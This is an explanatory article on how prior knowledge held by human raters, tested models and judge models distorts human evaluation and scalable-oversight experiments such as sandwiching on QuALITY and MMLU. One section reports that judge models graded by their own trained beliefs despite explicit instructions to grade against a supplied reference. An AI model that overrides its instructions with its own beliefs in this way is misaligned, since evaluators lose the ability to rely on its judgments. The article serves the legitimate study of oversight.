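# How prior knowledge of raters and models distorts human evaluation of AI

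## What prior knowledge does to an evaluation

In human evaluation of AI, people score or check what a model produces, such as a summary, an answer to a question or an argument. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them. Checking gets harder as models improve, because the person may know less about the subject than the model does. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they do, and researchers have tested such methods in experiments since the early 2020s. They want to measure oversight ability, which is how accurately people can, with a method's help, judge outputs on matters they did not already know. Prior knowledge, which is anything a person or a model knew about the material before the evaluation began, distorts that measurement.

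Suppose a rater (a person who scores or checks a model's output) has read *The Count of Monte Cristo* and gives a model's summary of it 6 points out of 7. The novel is the source, meaning the text or body of facts that the output is about. Because the rater remembers the plot, they will notice without opening the book if the summary never mentions the old prisoner who tells the hero where the treasure is. If the same rater then scores a summary of a novel that came out last week, which they haven't read, they can't tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out an important scene or invents one. They might even give it a higher score, because they see no mistakes to take points off for.

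The model's position changes too. The old novel probably appeared many times in its training data, but a novel published after its training cutoff, the date when that data ends, cannot be in it. Models can recall some sources from training without being given the text, which is called memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of a 304-page Harry Potter novel from one short prompt. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the same researchers report extracting hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word from its first sentence. They call the Harry Potter case extreme, and most books cannot be extracted whole, but a summary requires far less than the full text.

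In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested how much memory contributes to a model's summary of a book. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, five times from the full text and five times from the title and author alone. Models then compared the two sets pair by pair for completeness, giving each book a score between −25 (the full-text summary always won) and +25 (the summary from memory always won). On average, the full-text summaries clearly won. But *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above +20 in some combinations of writing and comparing model, and *Ulysses* had a positive score in most. The researchers suspect that models lose track of the middle of very long texts, a problem that summarizing from memory avoids. The comparing models saw only the two summaries, so an invented episode could have passed for extra detail, but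 the researchers read samples for four of the books with unusual results and mostly agreed with the models.

Memory helps models less on a wider set of novels, but it still helps. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) collected summaries of 150 novels from nine models. The models wrote 477 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average when given only the title and author, and 763 when given the full text. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared wording, the title-only summaries scored 3.6 against Wikipedia's plot summaries, not far below the 4.2 for summaries from the full text. Human summaries of unrelated novels scored 1.2 against each other, so the models evidently knew some of the plots from training. A 6 out of 7 for *The Count of Monte Cristo* therefore mixes the model's recall with its reading, and the rater's recall with the rater's judgment. Neither can rely on recall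 for a novel published last week, so the 6 doesn't show how well the model would read it or how well the rater would judge the result.

### Who knew what beforehand

Prior knowledge can distort an evaluation whether it is held by the rater, the model under test, or a judge model, which is a language model that many studies add to do the rater's job because people are slow and expensive. For each of them, it matters whether they already know the source or the answer. For example, someone who read a novel ten years ago may have forgotten a detail needed to answer a question, such as who wrote a letter, but will still notice when a summary gets the ending wrong. If they had only seen a quiz about the novel, they might know the right option and nothing else about the book.

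A rater who already knows the answer doesn't need to weigh what the model says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this partly explains an encouraging early result from Anthropic, in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Prior knowledge of a source can also undermine experiments that rely on an information gap, a deliberate difference in access to that source. In some debate experiments, for instance, two debaters who can read a passage argue for opposing answers before a judge who cannot. If the judge read the passage years ago, they already have the information the experiment was meant to withhold. Raters may also bring a prior belief, an opinion they held before the evaluation, which may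 be false.

If the model under test already knows the source, its output may come from training when the experimenter thinks it came from the text in the prompt. If the model already knows the answer, that is usually because of contamination, meaning that its training data included the test material or the source of that material. Contamination can also inflate results about people. A rater who accepts everything the model says is right exactly as often as the model. If the model gets 90% of a contaminated test right and would get 70% of a fresh one, this rater scores 20 points higher on the contaminated test, despite exercising no judgment on either.

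Judge models have the knowledge of a very well-read rater, and they use it even when told not to. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen judge models to grade answers strictly against a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge model that followed its instructions would have graded as accurately as before. On a set of science questions, with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The typical error was to reject an answer that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers instead chose wrong references that agreed with the judge model's prior beliefs, which suggests that it came from knowledge learned in training rather than trouble following the instructions.

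The failure is much weaker in some newer models. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Qwen-3-30B lost about 49 points, while its version that reasons at length before answering lost about 14. Larger size alone did not help. Even so, an experimenter cannot make a judge model stand in for an uninformed person just by writing "use only the material below" in the prompt.

One way to measure the effect of a judge model's knowledge is to split the questions into those it can answer and those it cannot. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for eleven judge models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They scored the judging by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. F1 was between 86 and 91 on questions the judge model could answer itself, and between 33 and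 55 on the rest.

According to the paper, most of that gap has another cause. The models being judged tend to get the same questions wrong as the judge model, so more of their answers to those questions are wrong. The judge models also accepted answers 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were correct. A judge that accepts too many answers does well when most of them are correct and badly when most are wrong, whatever it knows. The share of correct answers is therefore a confound, a factor that affects a result and is mistaken for the effect under study. Prior knowledge is itself a confound in studies of oversight, and this case shows that trying to isolate it can introduce others.

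### Overstated accuracy, understated lift

Simple arithmetic shows how much difference prior knowledge can make. Let raters know a share k of the items in a test before they start. Write a_K for their accuracy on the items they know and a_U for their accuracy on the items they do not know, both with the help of the oversight method. The accuracy that the study measures is the weighted average

A = k·a_K + (1 − k)·a_U

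Oversight ability is a_U. Subtracting it from A leaves the overstatement:

A − a_U = k·(a_K − a_U)

If raters already know 30% of the items (k = 0.3), and their accuracy is 95% on those (a_K = 0.95) and 65% on the rest (a_U = 0.65), measured accuracy is 0.285 + 0.455 = 0.74. This overstates their oversight ability, which is their accuracy on unfamiliar items, by 9 percentage points. A reader can't detect the overstatement from the 74% alone, because the same result could come from raters with different oversight abilities. It would be 74% if they had no prior knowledge, and 53%, barely better than chance when there are two options, if they knew half of the items and judged those with 95% accuracy.

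Researchers who study contamination use the same quantity for models. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call it the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on a whole benchmark minus its score on the part that shows no contamination. The gain depends on k because it is calculated from the score on the whole benchmark rather than on the contaminated part, so a large advantage on two questions out of thousands adds little to it, as it should.

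A large k does not by itself imply a large error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that family of models, estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. This means a_K and a_U were about equal. Either the model gained nothing from having met the material, or the detection method sorted the questions badly. Singh and colleagues found that common detection methods miss many contaminated items. Missed items raise the score of the supposedly clean part, which hides some of the gain. Two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, had both high contamination and a high estimated gain.

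The formula also holds only if known and unknown items are equally hard. Often the known items are easier, since people tend to know the easier facts and the more famous books. Suppose the raters in the example would have scored 75% on the 30% of items they knew, even without that prior knowledge. Their ability over the whole test would then be 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.68. The overstatement would be 6 points instead of 9, so subtracting 9 would overcorrect. If raters start with firm false beliefs, a_K may also be lower than a_U, and measured accuracy then understates oversight ability.

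Many studies avoid reporting raw accuracy and report lift, which is accuracy with the oversight method minus accuracy on a stated baseline. A common choice is the blind baseline, the accuracy of a rater or judge model who gets only the question and the answer choices. (Some papers speak of a "naive" or "blind" judge.) Lift looks like a cure for the problem, because whatever the raters knew beforehand raises both numbers and ought to cancel. It does cancel, but the known items stay in the average. Let b_K and b_U be blind accuracy on known and unknown items. Then

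measured lift = k·(a_K − b_K) + (1 − k)·(a_U − b_U)

Someone who already knows the answer gets it right with or without help, so the known items show almost no lift and pull the average down. In the example below, blind accuracy is 0.95 on the known items and 0.50 on the rest.

| | Known items (30%) | Unknown items (70%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the method | 95% | 65% | 74% |
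| Blind accuracy | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |
| Lift | 0 points | 15 points | 10.5 points |

The method adds 15 points on questions where raters need it, but the study reports a lift of 10.5. The same answers therefore give an accuracy that is 9 points too high and a lift that is 4.5 points too low. Whether prior knowledge makes an oversight method look better or worse depends on which number a paper emphasizes, so a critic who says only that "the raters knew some of the answers" hasn't said whether the result is too high or too low.

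Prior knowledge shrinks the measured difference between two methods, just as it shrinks lift. If debate is 10 points better than a rival method on unfamiliar items, and both reach 95% on the 30% of items that raters already know, the study will show a difference of 7 points. Detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many judgments, so researchers running a study of ordinary size may well find no difference and conclude that the methods are equally good.

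Lift errs on the low side only under two conditions. First, the method must help less on known items than on unknown ones, which can fail when raters half-remember the material. Suppose they vaguely remember a story and score 70% blind, then 95% once the model's argument reminds them of it. Lift on the known items is now 25 points, which raises the average to 18, above the true 15. Second, the baseline must come from people who knew as much as the raters did. If it comes from a separate group who knew nothing and scored 50% by guessing, measured lift is 74 − 50 = 24 points, which brings back the full 9-point overstatement.

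### Why someone still has to know the source

Experimenters cannot keep everyone who knows the source out of the study, because they need ground truth, the answer or rating that counts as correct when they compute accuracy. For a summary of a novel, ground truth has to come from people who have read the novel. A rater who knows *The Count of Monte Cristo* well is a good source of ground truth about its summary, but that rater's success is not evidence of what a person could do without having read the book.

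One study may therefore need informed and uninformed people in separate roles. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes such a design, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before under the name sandwiching. The researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary participants and worse than experts. The participants, who lack some crucial knowledge, try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts judge how well the participants did only at the end. If a participant is already an expert, their results reflect their expertise rather than their oversight of the model. Bowman and colleagues therefore excluded two of their ten participants, who had done far better than the rest without any help.

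Similar roles appear in OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Wu, Ouyang and colleagues collected training feedback from people who had not read the whole books, then had two people read each of 40 new books for the final test. Hiring such readers is expensive, and it is cheaper to use a test with an answer key, because informed people have already supplied the answers before the study starts. Bowman and colleagues also did this, using QuALITY and MMLU, two tests that have since been used in much of the research on scalable oversight.

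### QuALITY and MMLU

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test built from 381 English texts and 6,737 questions with four options each. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and many are close to 5,000. Three quarters are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Question writers read each text in full before writing questions about it, and three to five other people then read it without a time limit and answered them. The majority answer became the ground truth. It differed from the question writer's intended answer in about 4% of cases, so even people who have read the whole text sometimes disagree.

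A second group of people had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. As a group, they failed on half of the questions, and these make up the "hard" subset. On a sample of questions, new readers with unlimited time agreed with the answer key 93.5% of the time. Their answers had not been used to make the key, so 93.5% is a more realistic ceiling for an oversight method than 100%.

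On QuALITY, the best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Pang and colleagues ran this blind test to look for accidental clues, such as a correct option that sounds more plausible than the others. Because such clues can raise the score, a blind score above chance doesn't prove that anyone has read the story. QuALITY uses forgotten magazine fiction, which human raters are unlikely to have read. Pang and colleagues criticized an earlier test, NarrativeQA, for using famous books and films that are widely discussed in training data.Obscure stories avoid much of that discussion, but the stories themselves may still be in training data because anyone can download them from Project Gutenberg. A model is therefore more likely than a rater to have seen a QuALITY story before.

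MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. The source of each question is a whole exam subject rather than a passage, so prior knowledge of the source is education in that subject. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, using top exam candidates' results where available and educated guesses otherwise.

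An experimenter can withhold a QuALITY story from raters but can't remove the chemistry they learned at school. On MMLU, the share k therefore depends on whom the study recruits, and it varies by subject for each person. Models have a further advantage on MMLU because students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice papers for graduate and medical licensing exams. A model's training data could have included those questions with their answers.

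## Raters who already know some of the answers

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a language model each answered 57% of a set of exam questions correctly on their own. People who could consult the model answered 75% correctly. They may have learned to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which would show an ability to oversee it. But they may also just have known different things from the model, answered the questions they knew and accepted its answers to the rest. The difference matters with better models because a rater who contributes only knowledge has nothing to add once the model knows everything the rater does.

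### The sandwiching design

Cotra used medical advice to illustrate sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. A language model has memorized far more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. Participants without medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, and they may not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. Doctors check the model's advice only once the participants are convinced that it is reliable. If the doctors find serious mistakes, the researchers change the method and start over. They want a method that works the first time, since nobody could do the doctors' checking for a model that is better than every expert.

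Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software. A user who knows little about software development works with a model on a document that describes what a program should do, and an expert judges how closely the document matches what the user wanted.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using an answer key instead of experts and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. The experiment still required participants who lacked knowledge that the model had.

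### People and model together

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labeling company, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained by Anthropic. It did not automatically receive the question or the answer options, so participants decided what to tell it, and they could reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again. For QuALITY, both the model and the participant had the story, but the participant had only five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

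| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the third row, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a program trained to predict human preferences picked which reasoning to use for the model's answer. People with the model still did about 10 points better than this stronger baseline on both tests. On MMLU, however, the model had little advantage over the participants. It did no better than they did when asked directly, and at its best it only matched their combined vote without help, which was 66.0%.

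The participants' notes describe real attempts to check the model's answers. On MMLU they asked for facts and definitions before they asked for an answer, turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, and learned to distrust the model's arithmetic. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. If these habits produced the gain, the gain reflects the participants' ability to oversee the model.

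Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which strategies worked, but acknowledge that this feedback removes a major difficulty of scalable oversight. They doubt that it taught anyone the exam material, since the questions were so varied. Accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the work. Since everyone answered the assisted questions first, any lasting learning would have raised the unaided scores and made the benefit of using the model look smaller.

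But the feedback also told participants how often the model was right, and on which subjects, which a person needs to know to decide when to defer. They could have learned this from the first ten or twenty questions, so the small rise between halves doesn't rule out this explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments on people advised by AI and found tentative signs that people and AI perform better together when people learn the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with gains over the better of the person or the AI alone when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

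### Dropping the best participants

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well without the model. The one excluded from the MMLU group got 84% right, against an average of 57% for the other four, and the one excluded from the QuALITY group got 89%, against 49%. Both beat the model's best score. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

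The paper acknowledges that excluding the strongest participants creates a selection effect, because it makes cases in which the model doesn't help harder to see. The scores limit how much this could have changed the average lift. The four remaining MMLU participants gained 18.2 points on average, and the excluded participant could have gained at most 16 before reaching a perfect score. Average lift for all five would have been 17.8 points with that maximum gain and 14.6 with no gain. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives between 22.6 and 24.8 points, compared with the 28.2 reported for the four. The exclusions therefore explain only a small part of the gain, unless the model made the two best participants much worse.

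Excluding raters who already know many of the answers is defensible if the aim is to measure oversight ability. But this removes whole people, while prior knowledge varies from question to question. The four people who remained on MMLU still got 57.2% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so they too must have known many of the answers.

### What longer conversations mean

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of the experiment and counted the messages participants sent before answering. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up right and 5.60 when they ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, or a drop of about 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 75%. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also right less often, although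 some had praised this technique in their notes. Bowman's team had repeated the experiment with a stronger model, where the difference was larger (3.61 messages before right answers and 5.80 before wrong ones).

Recchia and colleagues infer from this pattern that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. On QuALITY, participants sent about as many messages before right answers (4.53) as before wrong ones (4.54). That fits the explanation, because nobody could already know the answers about a story they had not read.

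Difficulty could produce the MMLU pattern without any such strategy, because people may talk longer about a hard question and still get it wrong more often, however well they examine the model's claims. The reanalysis doesn't adjust for difficulty, but this should be possible, since four people answered each question with the model's help. If those who talked longer about a question were also wrong more often than the others who answered it, its difficulty could not be the reason. This comparison still wouldn't show what each person knew beforehand, because they answered a different set of questions alone. The statistical tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they come from four people and 100 questions, so the evidence for the pattern is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.013 suggests.

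The QuALITY result is slight evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since QuALITY questions also vary in difficulty. But the five-minute limit may have cut short what would have been the longest conversations. Hard questions also don't always lead to long conversations. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer MMLU questions alone and with a chatbot. In its pilots, most participants found college mathematics so hard that they tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion.

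The length of the conversations also fits poorly with the simplest version of the strategy, in which participants answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. That would take no messages for a question they know and one for any other. Bowman's participants sent more than four on average even when they were right. They could have questioned the model at length and then deferred anyway, but the number of messages can't show whether they did.

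### What the strategy alone would score

Neither paper calculates how well people would do if they only answered or deferred, but the published accuracies are enough for an estimate. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer or guesses among the four options, and let k be the share of questions they know. Their accuracy alone on MMLU is then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

which gives k = (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.429. They knew 42.9% of the answers. Now suppose that they answer those questions themselves and accept whatever the model says on the rest, where it is right 57.2% of the time:

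0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756

The strategy would score 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%, so people who never checked anything the model told them could have produced the whole gain. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives k = 0.315 and a prediction of 72.0%, 4.8 points below the observed 76.8%.

The close match on MMLU is partly luck. With only 100 questions in each condition, the human scores have a standard error of roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on how much participants struggled with the same questions. The 4.8-point gap on QuALITY is between one and two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that participants did more than answer or defer.

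The prediction also depends on three assumptions. Participants must either know an answer or have no idea, they must know which, and the model's errors must be unrelated to what participants know. The next table shows how the prediction for MMLU changes when we change these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Predicted accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| As above | 75.6% |
| Participants get the model to perform at its best (65.6%) | 80.4% |
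| Participants can rule out two options when they don't know the answer, but defer anyway | 63.4% |
| The model gets 70% right on questions that participants know, and fewer on the rest | 70.1% |
| The model knows everything that participants know | 57.2% |

Partial knowledge matters less than the third row suggests. A person who has ruled out two options would probably not accept either just because the model proposed it. If they instead guess between the remaining two, and the model's wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, the prediction returns to 75.6%. This person rejects some of the model's answers, but only those they already knew were wrong.

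People also can't always tell how much they know. Chang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before each question. Within a subject, more confident people were right more often. But people who felt very confident about a physics question did slightly worse than people who felt only somewhat confident about elementary mathematics. So someone who trusts their own answer whenever they feel sure will sometimes overrule the model when they shouldn't.

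The assumption about the model's errors is the most doubtful. People and models both tend to know the easier and better-known facts, so the model is probably less accurate on the questions that people don't know. The size of this effect can't be determined from overall accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a related earlier result showing that a rule for combining human and AI answers generally can't be guaranteed to beat both using only their overall accuracies. If the effect is large, the strategy would yield well under 75%, and participants must have gained the remaining points in another way, such as by questioning the model.

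On QuALITY, k is instead the share of answers that people could find by skimming the story for five minutes, since they had not read it before. With the model's help, they had to skim the story and talk to the model in the same five minutes, so they probably found fewer answers for themselves. This would lower the prediction and leave more of the gain to be explained by checking. But if they got the model to perform at its best, at 66.9%, the prediction rises to 77.3%, which leaves no gain for checking to explain. The accuracies alone don't show which happened. The notes about looking up quotations suggest that participants really did check the model's answers, which they could do because they had the story in front of them.

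### Testing the strategy on new data

*ChatBench* provides another test of the calculation. Its main study had 650 participants, who answered questions on conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the five subjects, the strategy predicts 90% accuracy with GPT-4o and 76% with Llama. People who first answered alone and then consulted the chatbot scored 75% with GPT-4o and 70% with Llama. Their score with GPT-4o was about 10 points lower than the model's score alone.

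Most of the loss came from how participants asked their questions. They couldn't copy and paste the question, and many left out information or asked something slightly different. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the person got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always got it right when given the full text. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. Deferring to the model works well only if the person gets it to answer the right question.

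Participants in Bowman's experiment matched the strategy's predicted score, but that prediction assumes that people carry out the strategy perfectly, and ordinary participants fall well short of that. Bowman's participants may have come closer because they had more practice and saw the correct answer each time. If they made the usual mistakes and still reached 75.4%, they must have made up for them by catching some of the model's errors.

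*ChatBench* also compares each person's answers before and after they consulted the chatbot. Participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In a pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that changed from wrong to right matched the chatbot's answer. Participants could have reached those matching answers either by deferring to the chatbot or by carefully checking a correct explanation.

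Some evidence suggests that people do more than defer to the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated separately how well people work alone and how well they work with AI, and found that these are distinct abilities. People who worked well with the AI on questions it could solve also tended to work well with it on questions it could not solve (a correlation of 0.80). If people only deferred, they would gain only where the AI was right, and there would be no reason to expect such a strong correlation. Working with an AI therefore seems to involve some skill, though the study doesn't show how much Bowman's participants used it.

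### Better models leave less to add

Whatever Bowman's participants actually did, it is easy to work out how the answer-or-defer strategy fares as models improve. If m is the model's accuracy, the strategy scores k + (1 − k)·m, so its gain over the model alone is

k·(1 − m)

With k = 0.429 and m = 0.572, the gain is 18.4 points. If the model is right 90% of the time (m = 0.9), people with the same knowledge add only 4.3 points, and at 99% they add 0.4. These gains hold only if the better model's mistakes are still independent of what people know. If it has learned everything they know, they add nothing, whatever its accuracy.

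The strategy seems to get better when assisted people are compared only with unaided people. Its score with the 90% model is 94.3%, so its lift over the unaided 57.2% doubles from 18.4 to 37.1 points. An experimenter who made only this comparison would see growing success while the human contribution disappeared, so it is essential to compare assisted people with the model alone as well.

In actual studies, the benefit of combining people with AI also depends on which is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues discuss, found that the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone.

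### Questions that few participants could answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions chosen so that participants would know few of the answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery in the second experiment) and translation or grammar in Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

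In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Half of the participants also saw arguments that the model had written for both answers.

Participants got 55% right on their own. After the conversation, those who had not seen the arguments got 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had seen them got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. With two options, 55% corresponds to k = 0.10, and perfect use of the answer-or-defer strategy would have scored 77.5%. Participants' own knowledge could therefore have added only 2.5 points to the model's score, and they lost more than that by deferring imperfectly.

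The result supports the idea that prior knowledge helped Bowman's participants, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments differed in other ways. Recchia's participants had four questions instead of 100, and spent a median of about seven minutes on each. They received the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended, so lack of technique is a less likely explanation.

Some participants did show oversight ability. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining what it said in different replies, or both. Almost none of this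 came from prior knowledge, as only one participant reported having already known the answer. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose false claims are consistent.

In the main experiment, people had more time and could consult other sources. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that most but not all of the answers were correct; the actual share was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

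Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. Neither group beat the model. Participants moved less toward its answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the two apart. But after their research they were more confident in its answers than before, even the wrong ones. One participant wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" on a legal question. The guidance was often poor, too. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

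Ten more people answered the questions using online research but no AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Anyone who accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%, so the narrow spread in the main groups suggests that people in them often deferred to the model. But the group without AI answers was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

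Professional experience in law or medicine, or having learned an invented language, did not significantly predict how people did in the main experiment. Few participants had any such background, so this is weak evidence of what real experts would do, but it makes it unlikely that a few well-informed participants produced the overall result.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

Under the answer-or-defer strategy, the person decides which questions to leave to the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, bases the decision on the model's confidence instead. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that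 matched that answer.

The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human raters, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for all others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

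The gain over the AI alone is 1.6 points, because people were 10.8 points better on 14.6% of the sentences (0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6). As with answering and deferring, the gain is small because the model is strong and people can improve on it in few places. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. And since everyone could search the web, we can't tell from the accuracies whether the human advantage on the 280 sentences came from prior knowledge or from better use of what people found.

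The researchers also tested nine ways of showing raters the AI's work on the sentences where it was unsure. When raters saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, which is what deferring to it would produce. Only showing them the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. In a larger follow-up of this method, the majority vote was 84.5% accurate on these sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

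Practice clearly mattered by the last round. Individual raters from the same pool now got 82.7% of all sentences right without help, up from 75.1%. They had probably become better at the task rather than remembered the answers, because someone who rated 42 of the 1,918 sentences in the first round and 28 in the last would, on average, see fewer than one sentence in both rounds. For these more skilled raters, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

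## Raters who know the source or hold firm beliefs about it

A rater who knows the answer to an exam question can ignore the model's explanation. Knowing the source has subtler effects, because it changes how the rater reads the output. Suppose a summary of *The Count of Monte Cristo* has the hero escape from prison in one sentence and buy a yacht in the next. A rater who hasn't read the novel wonders where the money came from and takes off a point. One who remembers the novel may think of the treasure automatically and not deduct anything, because they never notice that the summary left it out.

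A rater who knows a story may miss an omission in its summary when reading only for sense, which raises the score. The same rater would catch the omission if they went through the plot from memory and looked for each event in the summary, which would lower the score.

Raters who know the source can recognize invented or wrong events that a newcomer would miss, and this can only lower the score they give. But when a rating form asks how clear the summary would be to other people, knowing the plot tends to raise the score. These raters find the summary easy to follow and may assume that everyone else will too.

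Since these effects differ in direction, prior knowledge can change which output raters prefer. Suppose one summary of a novel reads smoothly but gets two events wrong, and another is accurate but skips the links between events. Raters new to the novel will tend to prefer the first summary, while those who know it will tend to prefer the second. A developer comparing two models this way could pick a different model depending on which raters they hired.

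### Answering without the passage

People can answer some reading test questions from what they already know. Keenan and Betjemann, in *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test Without Reading It* (2006), gave people the questions from a widely used test without the stories they were about. People beat chance on 56 of the 65 questions, and got about 16 of them right more than 75% of the time. Children with a reading disorder did worse than other children on the questions that people couldn't answer without the story, but did as well on the questions that people could, so those questions failed to detect the difficulty that the test was meant to detect.

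Coleman, Lindstrom and colleagues found something similar among adults in *Passageless Comprehension on the Nelson-Denny Reading Test* (2010). Without the passages, 253 college students answered 44% to 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew 30% to 34% of the answers. They did better on questions about science passages (47% to 57%) than on questions about humanities passages (31% to 37%). The passages came from high school and college textbooks, so some students had probably studied the material.

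Scores without the passage also depend on the test taker's verbal ability. Among 115 undergraduates who answered the Nelson-Denny questions without the passages, those with verbal comprehension scores in roughly the top tenth of the population got 47% to 50% right, while those with average or lower scores got 34% to 37%. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* likewise reports that students answered questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, with accuracy well above chance, and that students with higher verbal scores were more accurate.

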